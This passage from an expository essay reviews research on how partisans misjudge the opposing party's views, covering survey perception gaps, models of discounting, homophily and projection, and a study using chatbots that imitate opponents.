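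Kardosh and Sklar's *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (2026) makes a similar argument from experiments in which people looked at sets of faces. When 45% of the faces were black, the average estimate was over 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that members of minorities stand out in perception and memory, so people form a mistaken impression before anyone asks them for a number. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022), Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues dispute that social knowledge adds to the error, since people also overestimate how many marbles are blue when most are red. But if rare things stand out, even marbles, then some of the error is in what people believe and not just in how they answer.

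Another possibility is that people exaggerate to express dislike. Ahler and Sood offered some participants five cents for each estimate within five points of the truth, but their answers were no more accurate than those of unpaid participants. The payments were small, and each version of the experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Other participants learned what share of the whole population belonged to each group, but this raised their estimates. They guessed that 36% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual. If about a third of adults are Democrats, gay, lesbian and bisexual Democrats alone would make up 12% of all adults, far more than the true share. Answering with sliders may have raised the estimates slightly, but participants evidently weren't checking their answers against what they had just read, and may have meant little more than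 "a lot" by the numbers they chose.

### How far apart the parties are

Since the 1970s, the American National Election Study has asked people to place themselves and the two parties on seven-point scales, for example on whether the government should provide more services or spend less. Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues (2015), in *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States*, analysed more than 20,000 responses on ten issues. The difference people saw between the parties was typically about twice the difference between where self-described Democrats and Republicans placed themselves.

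However, the survey asked about "the Democratic party", not its supporters. Many people probably thought of politicians, who tend to disagree more than voters do, so some of the apparent error may come from people describing politicians correctly.

The wording is less likely to explain why some people saw a wider divide than others. Independents saw the parties as closest together, while Democrats and Republicans exaggerated the other party's position more than their own party's. People with more extreme opinions also saw a wider divide, particularly on the issues where their own views were most extreme. A general preference for the ends of the scale would have appeared on every issue.

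A 2020 study led by the psychologist Samantha Moore-Berg avoided the problem by asking about the average member of the other party. SNF Paideia's *The divide between political parties feels big*, written by members of the research team, describes a survey of more than 1,000 adults. On a scale from 0 (completely closed borders) to 100 (completely open borders), Republicans averaged 25 and Democrats 61. Both sides thought the gap was about twice as large.

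Uncertainty about proportions can't produce this result, because people who were unsure and shifted their answers towards the middle of the scale would have made the parties look closer together. But a crude stereotype could lead people who know little about either party to exaggerate the distance between them. Westfall and colleagues noticed that people seemed to place Democrats to the left of the midpoint and Republicans to the right, even on issues where both parties' supporters leaned the same way.

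### How many opponents hold a particular view

In *The Perception Gap*, Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) surveyed 2,100 Americans for the organisation More in Common just after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans each said whether they agreed with seven statements. The other side and Independents then estimated what percentage had agreed. The table shows the statements for Republicans, slightly shortened.

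| Statement | Republicans who agreed | Democrats' estimate | Independents' estimate |
|--|--|--|--|
| Properly controlled immigration can be good for America | 85% | 52% | 65% |
| Racism still exists in America | 79% | 51% | 56% |
| Many Muslims are good Americans | 70% | 41% | 47% |
| Sexism still exists in America | 66% | 47% | 52% |
| The government should do more to keep guns from bad people | 65% | 47% | 53% |
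| Donald Trump is a flawed person | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| People are right to be concerned about climate change | 46% | 44% | 47% |

Democrats underestimated the share of Republicans who agreed with a set of statements by an average of 19 percentage points. Republicans made a larger error about Democrats, 27 points, on a different set of statements, such as whether most police are bad people. The survey's best-known conclusion is that each side thinks almost twice as many opponents hold extreme views as do.

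Yet Democrats' estimates stayed between 41% and 52%, while the true figures ranged from 46% to 85%. Democrats were accurate about Republicans' views of Trump and climate change, but Republicans were almost evenly split on those statements, so anyone who always guessed about half would have been accurate too. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have been off by an average of about 16 points for Republicans and 21 for Democrats. Complete ignorance would therefore be enough to produce most of the measured gap.

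This also casts doubt on one of the survey's more surprising results. The people least interested in politics had the smallest errors, which Yudkin and colleagues took as a sign that the errors didn't come only from difficulty with estimating. But people who knew nothing about the other side and guessed that half of it held each view would also have had small errors.

Ignorance can't explain the errors of the most committed partisans. The survey's most left-wing group thought that only 26% of Republicans would agree that many Muslims are good Americans, when 70% did. The most right-wing group thought that about 60% of Democrats believed most police were bad people, when 15% did. Ignorance might lead people to guess about half, but both groups thought that most of their opponents held a view that only a minority did.

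More in Common acknowledges that the choice of statements also affects the results. It counted a view as extreme if the opposing party would consider it so. The statement "Properly controlled immigration can be good for America" is also easy to agree with, even for a Republican who wants to cut immigration by half. A Democrat who expects Republicans to reject it may be wrong about their answer but right about the policy they want.

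### Whether opponents all think alike

People may also underestimate how much outgroup members differ from one another, which psychologists call the outgroup homogeneity effect. Wilder's explanation for why several agreeing opponents might count as one depends on this effect. In a 1980 experiment, George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed Princeton and Rutgers students a film of another student making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. The viewers then estimated how many students at that person's university would make the same choice. They generalised more when the student came from the other university, mainly when they had no strong expectations about what students there would do.

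Brian Mullen and Li-tze Hu combined the results of earlier studies in 1989 and found only a weak overall tendency to see outgroups as more alike. The tendency sometimes reverses, as Bernd Simon and Rupert Brown reported in 1987 when they found that members of a minority tend to see their own group as the more uniform one. Partisans also differ from the students who generalised most, because they have strong expectations about each other.

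The surveys of party supporters provide little evidence about this kind of error. Westfall and colleagues note that they compared averages, and that a full measure would also account for how much opinions overlap. If two parties' averages are one point apart on a seven-point scale, their supporters' opinions overlap a great deal when opinions within each party vary widely, and much less when they are all close to the party's average.

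More in Common's results leave unclear whether Democrats saw Republicans as divided or uniform. On average, Democrats estimated that 52% of Republicans thought properly controlled immigration could be good, when 85% did. Democrats may have thought Republicans were deeply divided on this. But the same average could come from some Democrats who thought nearly all Republicans would agree and others who thought hardly any would, each of whom would see Republicans as uniform.

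### What opponents value and what they would accept

There is less evidence about whether people understand their opponents' reasons. Westfall and colleagues cite research showing that people attribute their own side's views to careful reasoning and the other side's to bias. For example, Republicans may see their opposition to higher spending as prudence, while Democrats see it as self-interest. The accuracy of such explanations is hard to check, because partisans can be wrong about their own reasons too.

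Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, compared the moral concerns that liberals and conservatives reported with what people thought was typical of each side. People exaggerated the difference between the sides, largely because they underestimated how much the other side shared their own values. But they also overestimated how strongly typical members of their own side held that side's values, sometimes by as much as opponents did. Some of the error therefore comes from thinking that typical partisans on either side are more single-minded than most are.

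In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024), Puryear, Kubin and colleagues had about 700 Americans estimate what percentage of each party approved of wrongs that nearly everyone condemns, such as embezzlement, animal abuse and watching child pornography. On average, they guessed 23% for the opposing party and 13% for their own. The true figure was under 5% in both parties, according to *People Overestimate Political Opponents’ Immorality*, a Scientific American article by three of the researchers.

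People presumably don't want to accuse their own side of tolerating child pornography, so much of the error in the 13% estimate for allies probably comes from the usual difficulty with small numbers. The remaining 10 points of the 23% are specific to opponents. The difference between the estimates for opponents and allies was about two points smaller among the half of participants who could earn 50 cents for accuracy. That reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but it may mean that hostile exaggeration accounts for a little of the difference.

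The 23% average may also overstate how badly the typical partisan thinks of the other side. Individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so a minority of very high answers probably raised the average. In another of the team's studies, 38% of Democrats said that the average Republican would find cheating on a spouse acceptable. Only 11% of Republicans did, so those Democrats were wrong, but the other 62% were right.

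### What opponents think of one's own side

Moore-Berg's team asked members of each party to rate how much they liked the other party's members and how evolved and civilised they considered them. Participants then estimated how the average member of the other party would rate the participants' own side. On average, both parties thought the other disliked and dehumanised them about twice as much as it really did. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*, at least 70% of people in each party made this mistake, so the result was not due to a few very suspicious people.

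People may be pessimistic in general about what others think of them. Across seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people, Lees and Cikara found that participants overestimated how badly an outgroup would view their own group's behaviour when the groups were competing, but not when they were cooperating. But participants also made the same kind of error about an unnamed group and even about other members of their own group.

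Similar errors occur outside the United States. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a study in which the vast majority of both Jews and Arabs opposed violence between their groups, but each group thought the other was significantly less opposed to it. Uncertainty could again explain some of this error, since nearly any wrong guess about the size of a vast majority will be too low.

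### How much of the error is about opponents

One way to allow for these problems is to compare people's errors about opponents with errors that don't involve opposition. These can be the errors that a party's own supporters or Independents make about the same party, or people's errors about their own side. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Study and subject | Error about opponents | Error in the comparison | Difference |
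|--|--|--|--|
| Ahler and Sood, who Democrats are | 28.6 | 20.1 (Democrats) | 8.5 |
| Ahler and Sood, who Republicans are | 20.7 | 15.3 (Republicans) | 5.5 |
| Yudkin and colleagues, Republicans' views | 19 | 13 (Independents) | 6 |
| Yudkin and colleagues, Democrats' views | 27 | 20 (Independents) | 7 |
| Puryear and colleagues, approval of wrongs | at least 18 | at least 8 (own side) | 10 |

In all three studies, people's estimates are off by 5 to 10 points more for opponents than for their own side. This difference is less than half of the total error about opponents in most cases. The true effect of being an opponent could be larger, because people may have false beliefs about their own side too, and subtracting the error about their own side removes those along with the survey effects. It could also be smaller, because most people know fewer opponents than allies and are presumably less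 sure about them, so they may shift their estimates of opponents further towards a typical value.

Uncertainty therefore probably explains much of the error in estimated percentages, particularly among people who pay little attention to politics. The evidence that partisans exaggerate their opponents' extremity comes more from the perceived distance over immigration, which uncertainty would have narrowed, and from committed partisans who misjudged which side of a question most of their opponents take. The evidence that partisans see their opponents as more alike than they are is much weaker, because these surveys mostly asked for an average or a percentage. A better test would ask each person to draw the whole range of opinion they imagine in the other party and say how sure they are of it.

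## Whether discounting causes these errors

Partisans misjudge their opponents more than their own side, and they often give opponents' opinions less weight. This discounting could cause the misjudgments, since people who dismiss what a group says are unlikely to correct a wrong impression of it. But discounting can produce only certain kinds of error, and those errors could also have several other causes.

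### What discounting does to a wrong impression

Suppose a Democrat thinks that 60% of Republicans hold an extreme view on some issue. The Democrat is about as sure of this as if they had already met ten Republicans, six of them extreme. They then hear 20 randomly chosen Republicans say what they think, and six express the extreme view. The new estimate is:

(6 + extreme statements, weighted) / (10 + all statements, weighted)

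If the Democrat gives each statement full weight, the estimate is 12/30, or 40%. If the Democrat counts each statement as a fifth of an observation, the six extreme statements add 1.2 to the numerator and all 20 statements add 4 to the denominator, so the estimate is 7.2/14, or 51%. The table also shows the estimates after the Democrat hears from 100 Republicans, 30 of them extreme.

| How the Democrat treats the statements | Estimate after 20 | Estimate after 100 |
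|--|--|--|
| Gives them all full weight | 40% | 33% |
| Counts every statement at one fifth | 51% | 40% |
| Ignores them all | 60% | 60% |
| Counts extreme statements fully and moderate ones at one fifth | 64% | 67% |

Discounting every statement equally slows learning but doesn't change the belief people eventually reach. A Democrat who gives each statement one fifth of its full weight learns as much from 100 Republicans as a fully trusting listener learns from 20. Equal discounting also preserves errors in either direction. If the Democrat had started at 10%, full weight would have brought them to 23% and a weight of one fifth only to 16%, so they would have gone on thinking Republicans more moderate than they are. Equal discounting therefore can't explain why people mostly err by overestimating how extreme their opponents are, and the original mistake must have another cause.

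Discounting moderate statements more than extreme ones creates an error of its own. As the Democrat in the last row hears more Republicans, the estimate gets worse, approaching 68%. This happens only if the imbalance is large. The estimate will fall below 60% unless a moderate statement gets less than about 0.29 times the weight of an extreme one. If it got 0.9 times the weight, the estimate would eventually settle at 32%, close to the truth.

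The outgroup discount in the 2020 election experiment was much too small to explain these errors. Participants gave opponents' predictions about a tenth less weight than allies'. A Democrat who gave Republicans' statements a tenth less than full weight would estimate 41% instead of 40%.

That experiment also measured trust in predictions about the world, and people can learn what their opponents think without trusting those predictions. If discounting did blur people's view of what opponents think, as it does in the formula Steiglechner and colleagues used for their simulated listeners, opponents would seem closer to undecided than they are, not more extreme.

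Discounting could cause the errors seen in surveys only if people did more than distrust their opponents' judgement. For example, they might notice or remember extreme opponents more than moderate ones, or doubt that the moderates are sincere or typical.

### Learning more from hostile acts

In *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms*, Orit Nafcha and Uri Hertz used a computer game to test for uneven learning. Each of 680 people moved a figure around a grid to collect stars, alongside four other players. Instead of moving, a player could "zap" another, who then missed three turns. Most participants chose a team colour and had two teammates and two opponents. The four other players were really computer programs. Some zapped players who were closer to a star, while others moved away and looked for a different star. Their team colour did not affect their behaviour.

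Participants zapped the other team more than their own, even when none of the programs zapped anyone. They were also less willing to move into the other team's line of fire, which suggests they expected more hostility from it. After the game, they divided ten extra stars among the other players. When each team had one peaceful and one hostile member, participants gave more to the peaceful member of their own team than to the hostile one, but treated the two members of the other team alike.

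Nafcha and Hertz then fitted a model of how participants' expectations changed after each act:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (act − old expectation)

The act is coded as 1 if a player zapped someone and 0 if the player passed up the chance. The rate could differ between the teams and between hostile and peaceful acts. In the model, an act could also change what participants expected from the player's teammate. The table shows the average estimates.

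| Rate of learning | Own team | Other team |
|--|--|--|
| About a player who zapped | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| About a player who passed up a chance to zap | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| About the teammate of a player who zapped | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| About the teammate of a player who passed up a chance to zap | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Suppose a participant expects no zapping at first, and then a member of the other team zaps someone. The participant's expectation of zapping rises to 0.84 for that player and 0.22 for the player's teammate. If the same player later passes up a chance to zap, the expectation falls to 0.73 for that player but hardly changes for the teammate. The participant therefore holds one opponent's hostility against the other but hardly gives the other any credit for that opponent's restraint.

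The evidence for these differences between the teams is weak. Nafcha and Hertz fitted the model only to the 132 people who had met both kinds of player on both teams and had zapped often enough. The difference between 0.84 and 0.71 has an 89% interval from −0.27 to 0.60, and the difference between 0.14 and 0.02 has one from −0.06 to 0.44, so both include zero. A model without any learning about teammates fitted almost as well. The one clear difference was that participants were more inclined to zap the other team from the start, but they may have preferred to zap opponents rather than held a mistaken expectation about them.

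There was better evidence that participants learned faster from hostile acts than from peaceful ones, whichever team the player belonged to. If people likewise learn more from extreme statements than from moderate ones, whoever makes them, they should overestimate how extreme both sides are. That would help explain why people in Graham, Nosek and Haidt's study exaggerated their own side's moral concerns as well as their opponents'. However, zapping somebody is more noticeable than not zapping them, and an extreme opinion may not stand out as much from a moderate one.

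### Doubting that opponents mean what they say

A listener learns nothing about opponents' views from statements that seem insincere. Listeners are likely to doubt moderate statements more than extreme ones, since it is easier to imagine an extremist pretending to be moderate than the reverse. Suppose the Democrat in the example believes that half of all extreme Republicans hide their views. If 60% of Republicans were extreme, 30% of their statements would be extreme, which is what the Democrat heard. The Democrat can therefore believe every extreme statement, hear any number of moderate ones, and still see no reason to change the estimate.

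People do tend to suspect their opponents' motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, report five studies of 661 American partisans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Each side thought its own group was motivated more by love than hate, and its rivals by hate. In the first study, according to Pacific Standard's *Love and Hate in Israel and Palestine*, 285 Americans rated their own party as 23% more motivated by love than hate, and the other party as 29% more motivated by hate than love. Boston College's *BC psychologist points to motive attribution as prime factor* adds that financial incentives can correct the misunderstanding, so some participants may have answered carelessly or exaggerated.

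Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same pattern in samples of 635 and 641 American partisans. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much one of the parties, when in conflict, was driven by positive motives (empathy, compassion and kindness towards its own side) and by negative motives (dislike, disdain and hatred of the other side). On the positive ratings minus the negative ones, people's own party scored about 2.8 points higher than the opposing party in the first sample and 2.5 points higher in the second.

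Participants who felt more threatened by the other party rated its motives worse, but did not rate their own party's motives any better. Feeling threatened might make people suspicious, but people who think their opponents hate them also have reason to feel threatened. Because the questions were about "the other party", some participants may have been thinking of its politicians.

It is also hard to tell how mistaken the participants were, because each side's view of its own motives may be flattering and hostility between groups can be real. Weisel and Böhm (2015) studied sports fans and party supporters in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. They found that hostility towards the other group could be an important motive, depending on how bitter the rivalry was and whether people could hurt their rivals by withholding a benefit rather than harming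 them directly.

People also aren't always candid about their reasons. Someone who opposes euthanasia on religious grounds may argue in public that it would put pressure on disabled people, because that argument persuades more listeners. A listener who took this to be the speaker's real reason would be mistaken, but would still know that the speaker opposes euthanasia. Doubts about opponents' reasons therefore do little to justify doubting their positions.

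What people say to allies may be a better guide to their reasons, but they may tailor that too. Someone who gives different reasons to different audiences may believe all of them. Ordinary voters usually have less to gain than campaigners from hiding their reasons, so it makes sense to start by taking a voter's explanation seriously. A listener who is more sceptical should be equally sceptical of explanations from their own side.

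If people hide unpopular views, some may hide them from pollsters too. The perception gap would then overstate how wrong people are about their opponents' views. Hughes and Stewart did not ask participants how many opponents held particular views, so their results don't show whether people who suspect hatred also make larger errors about opinions.

### Seeing opponents as followers

People may think their opponents are sincere but only repeating what their party says. Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, found that people notice conformity in others more readily than in themselves. In one experiment, 44 Princeton students voted on 18 proposals after reading whether a panel of fellow students supported each one. They then saw votes attributed to another student, which the researchers had invented to match the panel exactly as often as the participant's own votes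 had. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the panel's influence on themselves at 3.07 and on the other student at 3.61. They also remembered the other student as having agreed with the panel more often than they had.

Another experiment tested whether people would judge others more generously if they knew what they had been thinking. Half of 64 Stanford students voted on three Californian proposals and wrote down their thoughts as they read. The proposals had no obvious partisan slant, but each was described as supported by one party and opposed by the other. Each of the remaining students then read one voter's thoughts and votes. Voters rated their party's influence on them at 3.97, while readers rated the party's influence on the voter at 4.84.

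Voters who had written more thoughts about following their party rated themselves as more influenced by it. The readers saw the same thoughts, but their ratings of the voters were almost unrelated to how many of these thoughts there were. So people can read someone's reasons and still make little use of them.

But the readers were probably right to suspect conformity. Voters sided with their party on an average of 2.38 of the three proposals, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. The error may lie more in how people see themselves than in how they see others. Pronin and colleagues also compared people with their peers rather than allies with opponents. But Pronin argues in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007) that people think they see the world as it is and therefore conclude that anyone who sees it differently is biased. If so, people should suspect opponents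 of bias more than allies, because opponents disagree with them more often.

Thinking that opponents copy one another is a reason to learn less about the world from them, but people can sincerely believe what they have copied. A Democrat who thinks 20 Republicans got their opinions from the same broadcaster should still count them as 20 Republicans with those opinions. The count is less informative about Republicans in general only if the 20 are unusually alike, for example because they are friends. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent people a sample is worth:

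n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people, and ρ measures how much more alike they are than randomly chosen Republicans. If ρ is 0.2, the 20 friends provide about as much information as four randomly chosen Republicans, so it would be reasonable to give each friend's statements about one fifth of their full weight.

People who believe their opponents conform could also give one opponent's statement too much weight as evidence about the group. A Democrat who thinks all Republicans follow the same leader might hear one extreme Republican and assume that the rest agree.

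### Expecting opponents not to change their minds

An accurate picture of an opposing group would also include how its members respond to evidence. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) asked 603 Americans how likely various factual statements were to be true, such as that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. Participants then received a message about whether the statement was true and answered again. They knew the message had either a 65% or a 90% chance of being right. Some participants also predicted how an earlier participant had responded to such a message, knowing that person's initial confidence and what the message said.

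Agranov and Detkova estimated how much weight people gave to their initial opinion and to the message, and how much weight others expected them to give to each. The table applies those estimates to someone who is 90% sure that a statement is true, then gets a 90%-accurate message that it is false.

| Confidence after the message | Neutral statement | Political statement |
|--|--|--|
| According to Bayes' rule | 50% | 50% |
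| According to how people responded | 54% | 57% |
| According to others' predictions | 39% | 72% |

People overestimated how much others would change their minds about neutral facts and underestimated it for political ones. However, only three of the 12 statements were political. For each of these, participants predicted the responses of people with just one level of initial confidence, so the estimates for political statements rest on very few cases. Participants also didn't know which party the other person supported, so they may expect everyone to be stubborn about politics, not just their opponents.

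Other participants predicted the average response of a group without seeing the messages its members had received. When the group's initial opinion differed from their own, they expected the group to move towards their view. For neutral statements, they expected it to move about 12 percentage points closer if the messages were 65% accurate and 18 points closer if they were 90% accurate. For political statements, they expected a shift of 9 or 10 points at either level of accuracy.

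Someone who expects opponents to ignore good evidence has a reason to treat their opinions as noise. A mistaken picture of the opposing group could therefore cause discounting instead of resulting from it. Overestimating how extreme opponents are could also cause discounting, since people may stop listening to someone whose views seem too far from their own.

### Hearing from too few opponents, or from unusual ones

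People can also get a wrong impression without discounting anything. If the Democrat in the example hears only four Republicans and gives them full weight, the estimate will average 51%, the same as after hearing 20 and counting each at one fifth. If the Democrat's news sources quote every extreme Republican but only a fifth of the moderate ones, the estimate will be 64%, the same as after hearing all of them and discounting the moderates. Researchers therefore can't tell from the final estimate alone whether the Democrat discounted Republicans' opinions or never heard them.

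One reason people hear little from opponents is homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. In *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) tested whether homophily could explain a related error. In a survey of 6,119 Americans, 67% supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but participants' average estimate was 37%. Supporters of both parties underestimated the figure.

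The simulated people in the study judge national opinion by combining their own view with the views of their contacts. In one version, when the population is large, the level of support they see is approximately:

supporters see s × k / (s × k + 1 − s)

opponents see s / (s + (1 − s) × m)

The true level of support is s. A supporter is k times as likely to be connected to a given supporter as to a given opponent, and an opponent is m times as likely to be connected to a given opponent as to a given supporter.

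Suppose two thirds of people support the tax and both sides prefer their own company, with k and m equal to 2. Opponents then see 50% support, which is too low, and supporters see 80%, which is too high. Because there are more supporters, the average estimate is 70%, slightly above the true figure. Homophily can therefore explain why opponents underestimate support for a popular policy, but not why supporters also underestimate it.

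Supporters underestimate it only if k is below 1, meaning they prefer the company of people who disagree with them. Even with k at one half and m at 3, the average estimate would be about 47%, still ten points higher than in the survey. Only about 3% of the combinations Landgren and colleagues examined produced an average error as large as the real one. In another version, where well-connected people attract still more contacts, about 6% did.

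Landgren and colleagues also let simulated people shift uncertain answers towards a typical value, as Guay and colleagues propose. This made the necessary assumptions less extreme. But shifting an estimate towards 50% can't turn a correct impression of 67% into an answer of 37%. People would have to start out expecting low support, which is the mistake the model was meant to explain.

The simulations did resemble the survey when opponents of climate policy held some of the best-connected positions in the network, as they might if the media gave them too much attention. Swapping fewer than 10% of the positions was enough, even when both sides were equally inclined to associate with people who agreed with them. Whether the media do this is uncertain. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that CNN's coverage of climate policy was overwhelmingly positive and Fox News's overwhelmingly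 critical, but found no clear bias against climate policy across television as a whole. Democrats who watched Fox at least once a week underestimated support more than Democrats in general did, though they may have differed from other Democrats before they started watching.

This work concerns opinion in the whole country, so it is only indirect evidence about how partisans see each other. Homophily means Democrats meet fewer Republicans, which should make them less certain about Republicans, but it biases their estimates only if the Republicans they meet are unusual. Media coverage is a more plausible source of bias, since extreme politicians and activists may get more of it than moderate voters. Such coverage could mislead even a Democrat who believes everything Republicans say. It could also mislead Republicans about their own party, which would fit the finding that people misjudge their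 own side in similar ways.

### Using oneself as a guide

People can also estimate a group's opinions without hearing from it, by assuming that its members are like themselves. Psychologists call this social projection. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005), a review and meta-analysis, found that people project more onto ingroups than outgroups. *They cooperate with us* (Riketta et al., 2008) notes that studies commonly find no significant projection onto outgroups.

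This habit alone could make the parties seem further apart. Suppose someone who condemns embezzlement doesn't know what either party thinks of it and guesses that half of each party condemns it. They are as sure of each guess as if they had met ten members and five had condemned it. If they then count their own opinion as ten more members of their own party who condemn it, their estimate for that party rises to 75%, while their estimate for the other stays at 50%. They now see a 25-point difference between parties that may be identical, though they haven't heard or discounted anyone's opinion.

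Projection might therefore partly explain why people in Puryear and colleagues' research overestimated how many opponents approve of embezzlement and similar wrongs. It could also explain why people with extreme opinions see a wider divide between the parties, since they may assume their own party is as extreme as they are.

Discounting explains less well why the most committed partisans in the More in Common survey thought that most opponents held views that only a minority did. If these partisans had merely failed to project their own views onto opponents, their guesses should have been closer to 50%. They had probably learned something misleading, or assumed that opponents must disagree with them.

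### Separating these causes

Molleman and colleagues measured discounting, while Yudkin and colleagues measured errors. To find out whether discounting causes the errors, researchers need to measure both in the same people and record what those people have heard from the other side. Even if the people who discount most also make the largest errors, the errors might have come before the discounting.

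An experiment could avoid this problem by giving all participants the same sample of real opinions. Participants would estimate how many Republicans hold a certain view, read what 20 randomly chosen Republicans had said about it, and estimate again. The researchers could tell some participants that these Republicans had answered anonymously, and others that these Republicans had been speaking to Democrats. If doubts about sincerity matter, the moderate statements should change the second group's estimates less. To find out whether people treat opponents differently, the researchers would repeat the task with opinions from participants' own party.

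Existing surveys provide some indirect evidence, because they show how errors vary with interest in politics. If the main problem were a lack of contact or an equal discount on everything opponents say, people who hear more about politics should make smaller errors. Uneven discounting and unrepresentative coverage could both make their errors larger. The overestimates in Ahler and Sood's survey mostly grew with interest in politics, and so did the errors in the More in Common survey, though guesses of about half may explain the More in Common pattern. People who follow politics closely also tend to be more partisan, so their larger errors could come from hostility as well as from what they have heard.

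## Whether hearing from the other side corrects the errors

If Democrats treated Republicans' statements as noise, even statements about their own views, listening to Republicans would not change Democrats' picture of the party. Researchers have tested this by asking people to estimate the other side's views before and after hearing from its members. For the estimates to improve, listeners have to believe that the speaker is sincere and that the speaker's views are a guide to what other members of the group think. A Democrat could accept that one Republican wants more immigration, for example, but regard that Republican as an exception.

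### Asking instead of imagining

Common advice for understanding other people is to imagine their point of view. In a survey for Eyal, Steffel and Epley's *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), 68% of 336 people predicted that this would make judgements of another person more accurate. The researchers then ran 24 experiments, with tasks such as spotting fake smiles and predicting a spouse's preferences. Imagining the other person's perspective did not consistently help, and overall it made people slightly less accurate.

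A further experiment with 104 couples compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner's opinions on half or all of the statements.

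| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Answers exactly right, out of 20 |
|--|--|--|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Asked about half of the statements | about 1.2 | about 7 |
| Asked about all of the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 |

Asking their partners improved people's predictions only for the statements the couples had discussed, probably because the statements were largely unrelated. Asking did not make predictors noticeably more confident. On average, they thought they had got almost 14 answers exactly right, but they had got about six.

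The couples had little reason to doubt each other, and each person predicted the answers of the partner they had asked, so the experiment can't show whether people learn from opponents. But imagining an opponent's perspective probably has the same weakness as imagining a partner's, since it provides no new information. A Democrat who imagines being a Republican can draw only on existing beliefs about Republicans, including mistaken ones. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on competitive negotiations, in which taking an opponent's perspective led people to overestimate how selfish the opponent would be.

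### Talking to a simulated opponent

The most direct test with political opponents used a chatbot in place of a person. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans to rate their agreement with six statements about environmentally friendly consumption from 1 to 5, and to estimate how a typical member of the other party would answer. Participants then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to answer as a typical member of that party, and made their estimates again.

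| | Democrats judging Republicans | Republicans judging Democrats |
|--|--|--|
| The other party's actual average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Participants' average estimate beforehand | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| The chatbot's position | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Average error before the conversation | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average error after the conversation | 1.05 | 0.54 |

Democrats thought the average Republican disagreed with the statements, when the average Republican moderately agreed. Their estimate was too low by d = 1.49, where d is a difference divided by the typical spread of people's answers. Republicans underestimated Democrats' agreement by only d = 0.24. Individual Republicans were less accurate than this suggests, because some guessed too high and others too low, which partly cancelled out in the average. Republicans made the larger errors in More in Common's survey, so which party is more accurate may depend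 on the subject.

After the conversation with the chatbot, participants' accuracy improved by d = 0.46 overall, with a larger gain among Democrats (0.71) than among Republicans (0.22). This improvement is evidence against the idea that people treat everything an opponent says as noise. In both parties, the average error fell about 60% as much as it would have if everyone had given the chatbot's answers.

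Each chatbot was more extreme than the party it represented. The Republican chatbot was still closer to real Republicans than Democrats' average estimate was, so Democrats could learn from it. But a Republican who started with an accurate view of Democrats would have become less accurate by believing the Democratic chatbot completely.

This study had no control group, so the conversation may not have caused all of the improvement. Participants answered the same questions before and after a polite conversation about the other party, and they might have guessed that the researchers expected them to revise their estimates. Most Democrats' estimates had been too low, so Democrats who raised them for this reason would have become more accurate without learning anything.

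There is some evidence that the content of the conversation mattered. Democrats improved slightly more when the chatbot's messages were closer in meaning to the six statements (r = 0.19), but the researchers found no such relationship among Republicans. More attentive participants may also have asked better questions and so received more relevant answers. The researchers did include control groups that discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot in other experiments, but in those they compared how warmly people felt towards the other party, not how accurately they judged it.

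The researchers also told participants to learn how the other party thinks about environmental policy. People who argue about politics in ordinary life often want to win, and may pay less attention to what their opponents believe. The study therefore suggests that people can learn from a simulated opponent when they try to, but it does not show that they usually do.

### Whether people would believe a human opponent

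A human opponent might be less convincing than a chatbot. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, who found that people see AI sources as less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources. A Democrat who suspects that Republicans hide their real views might therefore doubt a Republican who sounds moderate, but accept the same words from a chatbot.

In some ways, though, a person should be more credible than a chatbot. A Republican can report their own opinions, whereas a listener has to trust that a chatbot is imitating Republicans accurately. On the other hand, one Republican may be unusual, while the researchers presented the chatbot as typical of Republicans.

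For example, in one live conversation from another of the team's studies, a Republican told a Democrat that immigrants needed more help to integrate, but added that views like this were unpopular among other Republicans. The Democrat could have believed all of this without changing their view of the party.

That study measured how much people wanted to avoid their opponents by having 608 participants choose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes, with a human opponent or a chatbot, and thinking about their own death for varying lengths of time. On average, they found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a chatbot. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so a minority with a strong aversion to human opponents accounted for most of the difference.

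People can be reluctant to talk to opponents and still believe what they say. To test whether they do, researchers could show everyone the same answers, tell some people that the answers came from a Republican and others that they came from a chatbot playing one, and compare how much their estimates change in each case.

### Showing people survey figures

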